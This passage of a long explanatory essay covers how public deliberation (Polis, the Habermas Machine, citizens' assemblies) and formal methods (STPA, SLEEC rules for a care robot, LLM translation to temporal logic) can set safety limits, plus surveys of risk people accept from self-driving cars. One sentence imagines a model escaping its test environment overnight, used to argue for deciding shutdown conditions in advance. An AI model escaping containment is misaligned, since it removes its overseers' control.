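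Polis can still miss very small groups. Three households with ventilators among 200 customers would not form their own cluster, so the software would assign them to clusters based on their other votes. Anyone with the link can usually join, so a Polis map describes only the people who took part.

### AI-drafted group statements

In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that writes statements that a divided group might endorse. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that a norm is valid if everyone it affects could agree to it in rational discussion.

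Each member of a small group first writes an opinion on a question. A language model then drafts many possible group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The software combines the predicted rankings and shows the members the best candidates, which they rank themselves. They then write criticisms of the winning statement, the first model revises it, and they vote again. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that most of the comparison between drafts uses inferred preferences that no member has stated.

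More than 5,700 people took part in the experiments. When participants compared the machine's statements with a human mediator's, slightly more than 56% preferred the machine's, according to Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*. The margin is modest, and the human mediators were ordinary participants, so the result doesn't show that the machine is better than a professional mediator. The stronger reasons for using the machine are speed and scale. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) also reports that groups were less divided afterwards, and that participants preferred the revised statements to the first ones, even after allowing for the extra time and effort they had spent.

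In these experiments, the first statements reflected majority and minority views roughly in proportion to their numbers. After the round of criticism, the machine gave minority views more weight than their share, although critics often expect such systems to drown out minorities. For a safety limit, some extra weight might be welcome if the minority bears most of the risk. But the machine has information only on who disagreed, not on who bears the risk, so it would give the same extra weight to a factory owner who objects to the cost.

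Zaghouani reports the theorist Volpe's argument that Habermas never meant discussion to aim at consensus, and that software which searches for the statement most people will endorse may hide a conflict of values under agreeable wording. In response, Zaghouani would require every draft to include a line stating what the group still disagrees about. Participants could also trace each clause to the contributions behind it. To test whether a contribution mattered, the software would remove it, rewrite the clause and check whether the text changed. Zaghouani offers this as a blueprint for others to test.

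*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a later study in which people became less willing to join a discussion when they learned that AI would help to run it. The effect was strongest among those sceptical of AI. The study didn't show participants any AI-written statements, and good ones might have changed their minds. Still, if using AI puts sceptics off joining a panel on AI safety, the panel would lose the people most likely to ask for a strict limit.

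Habermas Machine participants still have to read, write and come back for the next round. *Habermolt* tries to remove that burden by giving each person an AI representative that deliberates for them. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels criticise simulations that replace real participation. Their worry seems well founded for safety limits, because a patient's AI representative can repeat what the patient said last month but won't have the information that the ventilator's battery has since started to fail.

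### Public input at AI companies

AI companies have tried some of these methods on their own products. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used Polis to gather principles from about 1,000 people for a project called Collective Constitutional AI. Landemore reports in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that the research model trained on these principles gave less biased answers in some areas than the one trained on Anthropic's own.

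The practice didn't become routine. Anthropic's new constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, came from a small internal team that consulted the model and a few outside experts. In 2025, the company used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 users about their hopes for AI, but those users never heard each other's answers, so the interviews were closer to a survey than to deliberation.

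OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme paid ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to design ways of consulting the public. Landemore advised the programme and says it never came close to what OpenAI's reach could support. There is no clear sign that it changed a released model. For *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, Moats and Ganguly (2025) interviewed some of the teams and found that they shared several mostly unspoken assumptions. Moats and Ganguly suggest looking for other forms of participation, perhaps outside the technology industry.

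These exercises were about how a chatbot should behave, and a poor answer from a chatbot usually does limited harm. A company that asked the public how many injuries its vehicles may cause would be going much further.

### Whether deliberation makes limits better informed

People do change their minds when they deliberate. Zaghouani cites research by the political scientist James Fishkin in which about 70% of participants changed their views when they believed their voice mattered. In Snohomish County, Hillary Moralez arrived hoping to stop the county from using AI at all but came to see its value for translation, while Dhruv Raithatha, a software engineer who used AI every day, began to think more about its social effects.

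A change of mind is weak evidence of better judgement, since one-sided witnesses would also change jurors' minds. Agreement between separate panels that heard the same evidence would be more convincing. The two UK juries offer a small test, because they had the same materials and facilitators. Their votes were similar on three of the four uses. On recruitment, 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose system B, while the Manchester jurors split evenly between the three systems. Another panel might well have confirmed the result for strokes and kidneys, but an employer who had commissioned only the Coventry jury would have been far too confident in its preference for system B.

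*Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial in which an AI assistant suggested wording to one person in a political argument. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views, but neither changed position on the policy. Improving the conversation could be enough when setting a safety limit, because people who still disagree may accept the limit more readily if they think the other side has listened to them.

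Voting rules can keep a small group's views out of the recommendations even when the discussion has been fair. Under the 80% rule in Snohomish County, six of the 29 members could block a proposal, but one or two could neither block nor pass one. A lone member with a ventilator at home would have had to persuade others. Organisers can reduce this problem by publishing minority statements with the members' reasons, similar to the appendix that Rhodes and her colleagues secured, so that the commissioner at least learns that someone at high risk rejected the limit.

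A grid operator could easily afford to run one panel. Each UK juror received £525 including expenses, or £18,900 for both juries. Snohomish County's 29 members received $500 each, or $14,500 in total, which is about $12.50 an hour for some 40 hours of work. The organisers also posted 15,000 invitations, delivered about 250 by hand and provided childcare, and facilitators and rooms cost money too. Repeating the process after every software update would be impractical, so it is better for a panel to settle the lasting value judgements and say what kind of change should bring it back.

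### Proposals for a global assembly

Some harms cross borders, and a county can't set limits for the companies that build the most powerful models. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments.

Some leaders of AI companies say they would like to slow down but fear that rivals won't. Landemore and Tang compare this to a stag hunt, a problem in game theory. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but each can leave at any time to catch a hare alone. For illustration, suppose a share of the stag is worth 4, a hare is worth 3, and waiting for a stag that escapes is worth nothing. With two hunters, waiting is better on average only if the chance that the other one stays is above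 75%. Hunters who have enough reason to trust each other will therefore stay without being forced.

For AI, this would require a way to verify what each company is doing and a witness that all sides believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised independent evaluators access similar to what employees have. Landemore and Tang reply that evaluators hired by the companies to judge them against the companies' own thresholds can't reassure a rival government. They want the assembly to be the credible witness.

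The argument depends on how each government values the possible outcomes. If a government values being ahead at 5 and a shared slowdown at 4, it will race even when it is certain that its rival will wait, and no witness can change that. Landemore and Tang believe a lead that might ruin everyone is worth less than a shared slowdown. They may be right, but their argument works only if the governments in Washington and Beijing also believe this.

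A worldwide assembly would also take years to organise. In her August essay, Landemore proposed starting with a consultation through the chatbots that about a billion people already use, which could produce a draft within months. People would then test the draft in online discussions, followed by national assemblies and a global one that could amend or replace it. She concedes that chatbot users don't represent humanity, that the first draft would have limited legitimacy, and that language models tend to compress the world's moral diversity. She answers that early democratic constitutions also excluded most people and that later generations corrected them, although this took more than a century in some countries.

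Campaigners have suggested more modest steps. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) included regional panels that would feed into scientific reports and summits. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign for citizen deliberation in international AI governance, published recommendations in July 2026 for the next UN dialogue on AI governance. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* questions the emphasis on lotteries and temporary panels, and argues for studying lasting publics and how they shape collective behaviour instead. Its criticism is fair on enforcement, because an assembly disbands after its last session and someone else has to notice if a company breaks the limit it set.

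Even a successful global assembly would suit only part of the work. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies are well suited to judging how much risk a society will bear for its goals, because that work benefits from slow, careful thought and seldom requires diagnosing an urgent technical fault. If a model escapes its test environment overnight, engineers have to respond by morning, but an assembly can decide months earlier which kinds of failure should oblige them to switch the model off.

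## Turning what stakeholders say into rules a machine can follow

Panels and assemblies make recommendations in ordinary language, such as Snohomish County's request that humans always make the final decision. Software needs rules that specify which event creates a duty, what action must follow and how soon. Engineers usually start by asking what could go wrong, then work backwards to the conditions that would prevent it. They can write those conditions as rules that a computer checks for contradictions. A home-care robot is a good example because researchers have published some of its rules and the mistakes they found in them.

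### Working backwards from a loss

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that engineers use mainly for safety-critical systems such as aircraft. It starts with losses. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) quotes the method's handbook, which says losses involve "something of value to stakeholders", such as human life, property or a clean environment. *E-LENS* (2025) also includes the loss of fairness or reputation. People can name such losses without knowing any engineering.

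Analysts trace each loss back to the hazards that could lead to it. As *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) explains, they then invert each hazard to get a constraint, a condition the system must satisfy. Next they map who controls what and what feedback each controller receives. They look for ways each control action could be unsafe and write scenarios that explain how each unsafe action might happen.

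Suppose a woman who will live with the robot says she is afraid of lying injured for hours after a fall.

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Loss | A resident dies because help came too late |
| Hazard | A resident is lying injured and nobody outside the home knows |
| Constraint | The robot must call for help within four minutes of a fall |
| Unsafe control actions | The robot doesn't call, calls when nobody is hurt, calls too late, or hangs up before giving the address |
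| Loss scenario | The robot sees the fall but finishes fetching the pasta before it responds |

Another resident might name a different loss, such as strangers coming into his home against his wishes. That leads to an opposing constraint, that the robot must not call if the resident refuses. It is better to discover this conflict while writing the requirements than after someone has fallen.

The Dutch study of a city's algorithm register, *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, tried STPA with outsiders. It examined Avola, a decision-support system that advises caseworkers on whether someone qualifies for welfare benefits. Participants marked what was missing on a large printed map of the system. A member of the ombudsman's staff pointed out that official records may be out of date. A legal adviser from a civil society organisation noted that the register couldn't show the conditions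 in which caseworkers decide. The researchers combined these points into a scenario in which an old record produces a wrong recommendation, a busy caseworker trusts it because Avola supposedly just applies the law, and someone loses benefits they are entitled to. Nobody could say how often this happens, and in its own assessment the city called errors "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them.

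The participants did only part of the analysis, however. The researchers thought the full method too complex for a workshop, so they merged the six participants' maps and wrote the losses, hazards and scenarios themselves. One loss was "denial of benefits eligibility". A person wrongly refused benefits might have said "losing my flat", which would lead to a stricter constraint requiring the city to correct its mistakes before the rent was due. The ombudsman's staff had a similar objection, and one noted that the meeting between citizen and caseworker was the only human connection on the map.

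The effort is worthwhile because later steps may not catch mistakes made at this stage. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) say that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to check that the system met its safety requirements, and they trace the failures to the requirements themselves. In the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the designers had not dealt with the failure of a single sensor. Bloomfield and Rushby also criticise the original plan for Safeguarded AI, which explicitly addressed only three of the eight steps they list for engineering critical systems and left out hazard analysis.

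### The five stages of SLEEC

SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) is a five-stage method for turning broad principles into precise rules, along with a simple language for writing them. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, illustrate it with ALMI, a prototype robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments cook, and calls for help in an emergency.

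1. Capabilities: the team lists what the robot can detect and do. Potential users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona helped to define ALMI's tasks. The list also shows which norms matter, since a camera that can spot a fall can invade privacy too.
2. Elicitation: ethicists, lawyers, users and others choose principles, find a practical stand-in for each one, and write rules. For ALMI, asking the user's permission stands in for respecting autonomy.
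3. Consistency checking: software translates the rules into logic and searches for contradictions and gaps, which the stakeholders then repair.
4. Implementation: engineers connect the terms in the rules to real sensors and actions, train the robot on examples of compliance and violation, and add guardrails that block forbidden actions while it runs.
5. Verification: software checks a model of the robot's design against the rules. In one illustration, the robot abandons its cooking task too slowly after a fall and calls for help after five minutes instead of four.

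A team may have to return to earlier stages several times, for example because a rule needs a sensor the robot doesn't have. If the team can't complete a stage, it cancels the robot, which Calinescu and colleagues regard as a good outcome.

The basic form of a rule is:

when *trigger* then *response* within *time*, unless *exception*

The exception can have its own response. Here are two of ALMI's rules in plain English:

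- Smoke rule: when the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within two minutes.
- Fall rule: when a person is on the floor, call emergency support within four minutes, unless the person does not agree, in which case do not call for four minutes.

### When the robot cannot obey both rules

Each rule is reasonable on its own. But suppose someone falls at minute 0 and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds *s* minutes later. The fall rule forbids a call from minute 0 to minute 4. The smoke rule requires one between minute *s* and minute *s* + 2. The robot can't obey both if the ban covers the whole of that period, which happens when

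*s* + 2 ≤ 4, or *s* ≤ 2.

The rules therefore conflict if the alarm sounds within two minutes of the fall. If it sounds after three minutes, the robot can wait for the ban to end at minute 4 and still call before its deadline at minute 5.

| Alarm sounds | Call required between | With a four-minute ban | With a one-minute ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | 0:00 and 2:00 | Impossible | Possible after 1:00 |
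| 1:00 | 1:00 and 3:00 | Impossible | Possible after 1:00 |
| 2:00 | 2:00 and 4:00 | Impossible | Possible at once |
| 3:00 | 3:00 and 5:00 | Possible after 4:00 | Possible at once |

Calinescu and colleagues propose shortening the ban to one minute. (The original ban is four minutes in their list of rules but three in their discussion of the conflict.) With a one-minute ban, the condition becomes *s* + 2 ≤ 1, which is impossible if the alarm comes after the fall. Any ban shorter than the two-minute deadline would work for the same reason.

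This repair doesn't cover an alarm that comes before the fall. Suppose the alarm sounds at 12:00:00 and the robot has until 12:02:00 to call. At 12:01:30, before it has called, the person falls and refuses help. The one-minute ban on calling lasts until 12:02:30, so the robot will miss its deadline or break the ban. It could have avoided this by calling as soon as the alarm sounded, but no rule required it to. Short bans can also form one long ban if the robot detects the person on the floor again every minute and gets a new refusal each time.

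Adding an exception for smoke to the fall rule would be a better repair. Calinescu and colleagues describe a guardrail that gives the smoke alarm priority, but their revised rules omit this priority, so a resident who approved the rules would not know about it.

The shorter ban also gives residents less control over who comes into their homes. After a resident refuses a call, the robot has to wait only one minute, instead of four, before it can call anyway, even if there is no fire. That may be wise, but an engineer fixing a timing problem could easily make the change without asking residents.

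### Four ways a set of rules can go wrong

*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) formally defines the problems that software can look for. The following tests restate those definitions in plain language.

| Problem | Test | Care-robot example |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | The robot has broken no rule so far but can't avoid breaking one | The smoke alarm sounds a minute after someone falls and refuses help |
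| Redundancy | Removing a rule would allow no new behaviour | Someone adds a rule to call within five minutes of a smoke alarm |
| Insufficiency | The robot could obey every rule and still do something the stakeholders want to prevent | No rule stops the robot from sending strangers a video of the fall |
| Over-restrictiveness | The robot can't do something it is there to do without breaking a rule | The fall rule forbids a call for someone who is unconscious |

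Some conflicts arise every time a rule applies. Others, like the one between smoke and falls, arise only in a particular sequence of events, which makes them hard to find by reading the rules. The software translates the rules into logical formulas and searches for a sequence of events that meets certain conditions. If it finds one, it can show it to people as a list, such as a fall, a refusal and an alarm, each with its time.

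In the table's last example, the fall rule treats anyone who does not agree as having refused, and an unconscious person can't agree. The robot must therefore wait four minutes before calling, and no rule requires it to call even then. Calinescu and colleagues' revised rule applies the ban on calling only to someone who is responsive. The robot then has to find out whether the person is responsive, for example by asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a reply. If it mistakes a groan for a reply, it will again treat the person as having refused.

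### How the tools did with people

Eight stakeholders, including an ethicist, a lawyer and a psychologist, wrote 233 rules for nine systems, such as a robot that helps people dress and a drone that looks for diseased trees. Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025) report in *LEGOS-SLEEC* that the software found 40 problems. The original paper by Feng and colleagues gives 62 in its summary, but its results for the nine systems add up to 68: 38 insufficiencies, 20 conflicts, eight redundancies and two cases of over-restrictiveness.

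The stakeholders had already reviewed the rules by hand, so the software found problems that careful people had missed. It took less than a minute for each system. But all eight stakeholders were co-authors of the paper, although they had not developed the method, and the developers went through the results with them. This is some evidence that professionals can use such a tool with help, but very little evidence about whether a retired bus driver could use it to check the rules for a robot in his own home.

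Kolyakov and colleagues later improved the tool's explanations and tested them on a philosopher, a psychologist, a doctor and a software engineer. Each person fixed a conflict with the old version and a different conflict with the new one. All four were 23% to 60% faster with the new version. If the two versions were equally good, all four would still be faster with the new one by chance about one time in 16.

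The participants also differed widely. On one conflict, the doctor was faster with the old version than the philosopher and the engineer were with the new one. A test of four people can't separate the effect of the tool from differences in skill and in the difficulty of the conflicts. The test also measured speed, and residents may still reject a quick repair.

### Language models as drafting aids

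Writing formal rules by hand is slow and needs scarce specialists, so researchers are trying to pass some of the work to language models. A common target is linear temporal logic, which describes how events follow one another. In this logic, "whenever the alarm sounds, a call eventually follows" becomes

G(alarm → F call),

where G means "at all times" and F means "at some later time". The formula looks like the smoke rule but has lost the deadline, because neither symbol refers to a clock. A robot that called a week later would satisfy it.

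In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) asked six language models to translate 15 requirements from real software documents into logical formulas, giving them two worked examples. Each model tried each requirement five times, which produced 450 formulas. Newcomb and Ochoa judged the models good enough to be useful in practice without special training. They contrast this with an earlier project that used a more complicated logic, where a specially trained model got 46.4% right and a general-purpose one got 2%. The models they tested were current around the end of 2025, so today's would probably do better.

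One of their measures is the chance that at least one of several attempts is correct. If a model gets a requirement right in two out of five attempts, one of those attempts chosen at random has a 40% chance of being right, and three of them have a 90% chance of including a right one. The 90% figure is useful only to someone who can recognise the correct formula. Newcomb and Ochoa therefore asked the models to explain which part of each formula matched which words, and they suggest drawing the formulas as timelines. Explanations should help non-experts, but a model that has misunderstood a requirement may still explain the wrong formula clearly.

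Language models can also supply common sense that people forget to write down. Suppose one rule tells a device to mute its notifications when its battery is low, and another tells it to send the user a warning. A person can see the contradiction, but the checking software treats muting and warning as unrelated actions. In *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*, Feng, Marsso and colleagues (2024) asked a model to suggest such relations between terms in the rules for the same nine systems. The model suggested 103, of which the stakeholders accepted 53. With those 53 added, the software found 13 more problems, all of which the stakeholders agreed were real.

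About half the suggestions were wrong, so people still have to check them. For a system that makes driverless cars give way to emergency vehicles, stakeholders accepted only six of the 25 suggestions. But checking took no more than half an hour for any system, and an accepted relation can be reused whenever the rules change.

The same paper shows why stakeholders need some automation when they write rules thoroughly. A lawyer and a doctor followed a step-by-step guide to write rules for a robot that assists people with dementia. They produced 57 rules, with 24 conflicts and 12 redundancies, too many to check by hand. A philosopher and a psychologist who also had the checking software ended up with 26 conflict-free rules for the same robot. Here too the participants were co-authors. With only one pair using each approach, the difference may be due as much to the people as to the software.

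Language models can also suggest repairs. Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu (2025), in *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, gave two small groups of experts 25 minutes to fix four errors in a set of rules. With a language model's explanations and suggestions, both groups fixed all four, one in half the time and the other in the full 25 minutes, though some of the experts had trouble with the rules' syntax. Each group then worked on another set without the model and fixed only two errors before time ran out. They may have been tired by then, although they had also had more practice.

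In these results, an error counts as fixed when the checker stops reporting it. Deleting a rule can also stop the report, and Kleijwegt and colleagues' prompt includes deletion among the model's options. For example, deleting a robot's smoke rule would remove a conflict over smoke alarms. A suggested repair should therefore go back to the people who asked for the rule, with an example of what the robot would do differently.

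### What formal rules leave out

Ordinary language lets people agree on a rule without settling every detail, including some that matter. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) discusses a rule for a robot asked to open the curtains. The robot should open them unless the user is undressed, but should open them even then if the user is "highly distressed". A sensor might rate distress from 0 to 100, and somebody has to decide whether "highly" starts at 60 or 80. Fuzzy logic, which allows a statement to be partly true, avoids a sharp cutoff, but somebody still has to choose how quickly "distressed" becomes "highly distressed" as the rating rises.

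Even "unless" is ambiguous. A rule might require the robot to open the curtains unless the user is undressed, unless the user is asleep. If a programmer treats this as one rule with two exceptions, the robot need not open the curtains when either exception applies. If the programmer splits it into two rules with one exception each, the robot must open the curtains for a user who is undressed but awake, because the rule with the exception for sleep still applies. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) therefore analyses the language of such rules and deals with ambiguities before translating the rules into logic.

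No list of rules covers every situation. If a resident chokes at the kitchen table, neither of ALMI's emergency rules applies, because the smoke alarm has not gone off and the resident is not on the floor. The checking software can find this gap only if someone has listed choking as a concern. A general rule to call whenever the resident seems to be in danger would cover choking, but it brings back the problem of vague words. The best compromise is probably precise rules for the emergencies people can foresee and a cautious general rule for the rest, even if the general rule sometimes causes an unnecessary call.

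The people who translate stakeholders' values into rules have a lot of power over the result. ALMI's designers translated respect for autonomy as asking permission at the moment of the fall. Someone with a cognitive impairment might say yes to any question, so asking would protect them very little. Another resident might have preferred to choose in advance which neighbour the robot should ring first. Rules for either approach could pass every consistency check, but the checks can't show which approach a resident would want. Resolving differences between residents requires a separate procedure for combining their answers.

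Residents can keep some control over the translation without reading logic. The stakeholders in the study of 233 rules found the sequences of events helpful, and a facilitator could read similar ones aloud: "You fall, you say you don't want help, and a minute later the robot is allowed to call anyway. Is that what you meant?" Two teams could also translate the same recommendations separately, and software could search for a situation in which the two sets of rules would lead to different behavior. The residents would then decide which behavior was right.

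## Measuring how much risk people will accept

Someone has to choose the numbers in a safety requirement, such as the four minutes within which a robot must call for help or the limit on how often it may fail. Panels seldom supply these numbers. The UK jurors who preferred accurate AI systems to ones that provided explanations never had to say how much accuracy they would give up for an explanation. Researchers can estimate how much risk people will accept by looking at what they already do, having them rate hazards, asking them for a limit, or offering them choices between combinations of risk and benefit. The results can differ by a factor of ten or even a hundred, so a figure is hard to interpret without knowing the assumptions behind it.

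### Behaviour and ratings

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed inferring how much risk people will tolerate from their behaviour, an approach economists call revealed preference. If millions of people drive despite the risk of being killed, the benefits must be worth that risk to them. Starr estimated that people accept about a thousand times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from ones they can't avoid.

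Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, point out that this method assumes society has already found a nearly ideal balance between the risks and benefits of existing technology. On that assumption, a driverless car with at least the benefits of an ordinary car only has to be as safe. But behaviour is poor evidence of consent when people have no alternative. Someone who drives to work because there is no bus may think the death rate is far too high, and a pedestrian crossing the same road has even less say over the risk.

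In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues asked people directly to rate 30 activities and technologies for risk, for benefit, and for qualities such as how new the hazard was and how far people could control it. These ratings help explain why two hazards with the same death rate provoke different reactions, since people find new, uncontrollable or potentially catastrophic technologies less acceptable. The method assumes that people can judge hazards they may know only from the news, and that they all use the scale the same way.

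The ratings also contradict Starr's assumption. According to Liu and colleagues, the 1978 study and a 2016 follow-up indicate that driving would have to be five to eight times safer for ordinary people to consider its risk acceptable. People still drive, perhaps because they need to travel.

### Asking for a limit

The most direct method is to ask people how safe something must be before they would use it. But many probably have no limit in mind and work one out on the spot from whatever scale the researcher provides.

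A percentage scale can mislead them. If a car avoids a share *r* of the accidents that human drivers have, it is

1 ÷ (1 − *r*)

times as safe. Avoiding 50% of accidents makes it twice as safe, 75% makes it four times as safe, and 90% makes it ten times as safe. On a slider from 0 to 100, the last ten points therefore cover everything from ten times as safe to perfect. A cautious person who drags the slider from 90 to 95 may think of this as a small adjustment, but has just doubled the demand.

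### Choice experiments

In a choice experiment, participants choose between options that differ in several ways at once. Researchers use the choices to estimate how much of one thing people will give up for another, so participants don't have to name the most risk they would accept.

Suppose the operator of the invented electricity grid shows customers pairs of contracts. Each contract offers a yearly discount and carries a yearly chance that the AI controller will cut the customer off for 40 minutes. A simple model of how much a customer values a contract is

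U = β_D × D + β_R × R + ε

Here D is the discount in pounds and R is the chance of a power cut in percentage points. The coefficients β_D and β_R measure how much each of them matters, and ε stands for everything the researcher can't observe, including careless answers. Each customer might see ten pairs. Software then finds the coefficients that make the customers' actual choices most likely. If V is the value of a contract without ε, the standard version of the model gives the probability of choosing contract A over contract B as

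1 ÷ (1 + e^−(V_A − V_B))

Suppose the software finds that β_D = 0.02 and β_R = −0.10. The ratio of the two, ignoring the minus sign, is 0.2, so a customer will accept 0.2 percentage points of extra risk for each pound. For a £50 discount, the largest acceptable increase in risk is

(0.02 × 50) ÷ 0.10 = 10 percentage points.

At that point the two contracts are equally attractive, so customers should split evenly between them. The predicted share choosing the discount is 62% if it comes with five extra points of risk and 27% if it comes with 20. Careless answers tend to shrink both coefficients by the same proportion, which leaves the ratio unchanged.

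Now suppose households with a ventilator dislike the risk 20 times as much, so their β_R is −2. They would accept only half a percentage point for the same £50. These households are so rare that a random sample of 1,000 customers would probably include one or none. The operator would therefore report a limit of ten points and miss the households with the strongest reason to object.

The model also assumes that a large enough benefit can make up for any risk. Some people would not risk a patient's safety for any discount, but the software would still calculate a price for them. Using money as the benefit is also a problem because a poor household may accept more risk for £50 when it badly needs the money, even if a power cut would hurt it as much as it would hurt its neighbours.

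The same method could answer the question the UK juries left open: how many points of accuracy would people give up for an explanation? Researchers would offer people AI systems with different levels of accuracy, with and without explanations, and calculate the trade-off from their choices.

### How much safer than human drivers

Most experiments on limits for autonomous control systems concern cars. For *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) surveyed 499 people in China. About half considered a future in which driverless cars provided everyday transport, while the rest considered ordinary cars. Both groups rated each risk on a list, such as one road death a year among 10,000 people, as never acceptable, hard to accept, easy to accept or fully acceptable. The researchers did not ask anyone how many times safer a driverless car should be. Liu, Wang and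 Vincent later repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea.

The share of people who find a risk easy or fully acceptable falls in a nearly straight line as the logarithm of the risk rises:

share = *a* − *b* × log₁₀(risk)

Comparing the lines for the two kinds of car shows how much safer the driverless one must be to get the same support. Suppose each tenfold cut in risk raises support by 20 percentage points, and the driverless car has 13 points less support at every level of risk. To match the other car's support, its risk has to fall by a factor of 10^(13/20), or about 4.5. With only about 250 people in each group, sampling error could easily move the gap by three points, which would change the factor to 3.2 (for a 10-point gap) or 6.3 (for a 16-point gap).

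For deaths, the actual ratio averaged 4.7 in China and 5.5 in South Korea, which Liu and colleagues summarise as "4–5 times as safe". The ratio was lower for injuries (2.4 in China and 4.0 in South Korea) and property damage (3.5 in both countries).

The table gives the highest death rate that half of the participants would accept, per 100,000 people a year.

| Country | Human drivers | Driverless cars | Actual road deaths |
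|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1.0 | 0.22 | 8.5 |
| China | 0.21 | 0.05 | 18.8 |

Participants in both countries accepted less risk from human drivers than they already face. Actual road deaths were about eight times the acceptable level in South Korea and about 90 times in China. South Korean participants accepted nearly five times as much risk from human drivers as Chinese participants did, but the ratio of acceptable risk between self-driving and human-driven cars was similar in both countries. People may be better at comparing two risks than at judging one on its own.

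The survey of 499 people can therefore support two very different limits. ASIS's *Risks of the New Ride*, a magazine article for security professionals, applied the ratio to a global rate of 17.4 road deaths per 100,000 and concluded that three to five deaths per 100,000 would be acceptable for driverless cars. The Chinese participants' own answers give a limit of 0.05 per 100,000, which is at least 60 times lower. A carmaker would presumably quote the ratio, and its critics would quote the absolute figure.

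In an interview, *Self-Driving Cars Can't Eliminate All Accidents So How Safe is Safe Enough?*, the Chinese team called its first result "not conclusive" because it came from a single survey. Liu and colleagues then tested it another way, by telling 120 Koreans about a driverless taxi five times as safe as the average human driver and comparing their answers with those of people who had read about a human taxi driver of average safety. The two groups found the risk about equally acceptable, at 4.61 and 4.62 out of 10. This fits the earlier result, but Liu and colleagues didn't test a taxi that was two or three times as safe, which people might have found just as acceptable. People still feared the driverless taxi more, rating it 5.36 for fear and dread, against 3.51 for the human driver.

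### Why people demand more of a machine

*How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) reports three studies, with 4,566 Americans in total, on why people want self-driving cars to be much safer than the average driver. In the first study, half of the 1,745 participants used a slider to show how much safer than the average driver a self-driving car would have to be before they would ride in it. The other half answered the same question about a human ride-hailing driver. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than average. At higher levels of safety, people were more willing to ride with a human than with an equally safe machine, which psychologists call algorithm aversion.

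Participants also estimated how many accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and the median answer was 66%. Those who rated their own driving more highly demanded more safety from the car, which makes sense, because a very safe driver gains nothing by switching to a car that is only slightly better than average. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement*, describe a 2019 study by the psychologist Michael Nees that reached a similar conclusion. Most of his participants rated their own driving as above average, so a car "safer than the average human driver" would have seemed to them like little improvement.

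Some drivers who rate themselves safer than average may be right. If nine drivers have one crash each and a tenth has 11, the average is two, and nine out of ten are better than average. If the tenth drove like the others, there would be half as many crashes. Someone who never drives drunk or while looking at a phone has good reason to think that the average overstates their own risk. So when people rate themselves highly at avoiding accidents, that doesn't prove they are fooling themselves.

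The second study avoided that problem by asking 896 people what percentage of drivers they were safer than. The median answer was 76%. Only half of all drivers can be safer than the median driver, so many participants in this study must have overestimated how safe they were.

If people demand very safe self-driving cars because they overrate their own driving, correcting that belief should lower their demands. In their third study, with 1,925 people, Shariff and colleagues told half of the participants that most people overrate themselves. Those participants' average self-rating fell from safer than 73% of drivers to safer than 61%. They also became less demanding of human drivers, but their demands of self-driving cars did not change significantly. Overconfidence therefore explains less about how safe people require self-driving cars to be than it appeared to in the first two studies.

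Distrust may explain people's lower acceptance of risk from self-driving cars better than fear does. Liu and colleagues described a car of average safety to 292 Chinese and 273 Korean students, saying either that a taxi driver drove it or that it drove itself. Both groups trusted the self-driving version less and found its risk less acceptable. Lower trust statistically accounted for the difference in acceptance, while greater fear did not, though fear did help explain why the Koreans were less willing to ride. Distrust can be reasonable, because passengers usually can't check a company's safety figures.

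People may also dislike harm more when it comes from something that was supposed to protect them. Shariff and colleagues cite an experiment in which people chose a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working over one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. The example specification for the grid controller is biased in a similar way, because it ignores the patients the controller saves. Many customers may see nothing wrong with that specification, even if designers find it perverse.

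### Newer surveys and the effect of experience

The surveys by Liu and Shariff predate widespread driverless taxi services, so most participants were judging something they had never used, and experience might change their answers. *Global drivers and barriers to the public acceptance of autonomous vehicles* (Saravanos, 2026) analysed a survey of 18,603 drivers in 17 countries about cars that drive themselves in some conditions but can ask the driver to take over. Drivers' experience with features such as automatic emergency braking or lane keeping only weakly predicted whether they intended to use such a car. Expecting the car to be useful and enjoyable, and expecting others to approve, were stronger predictors.

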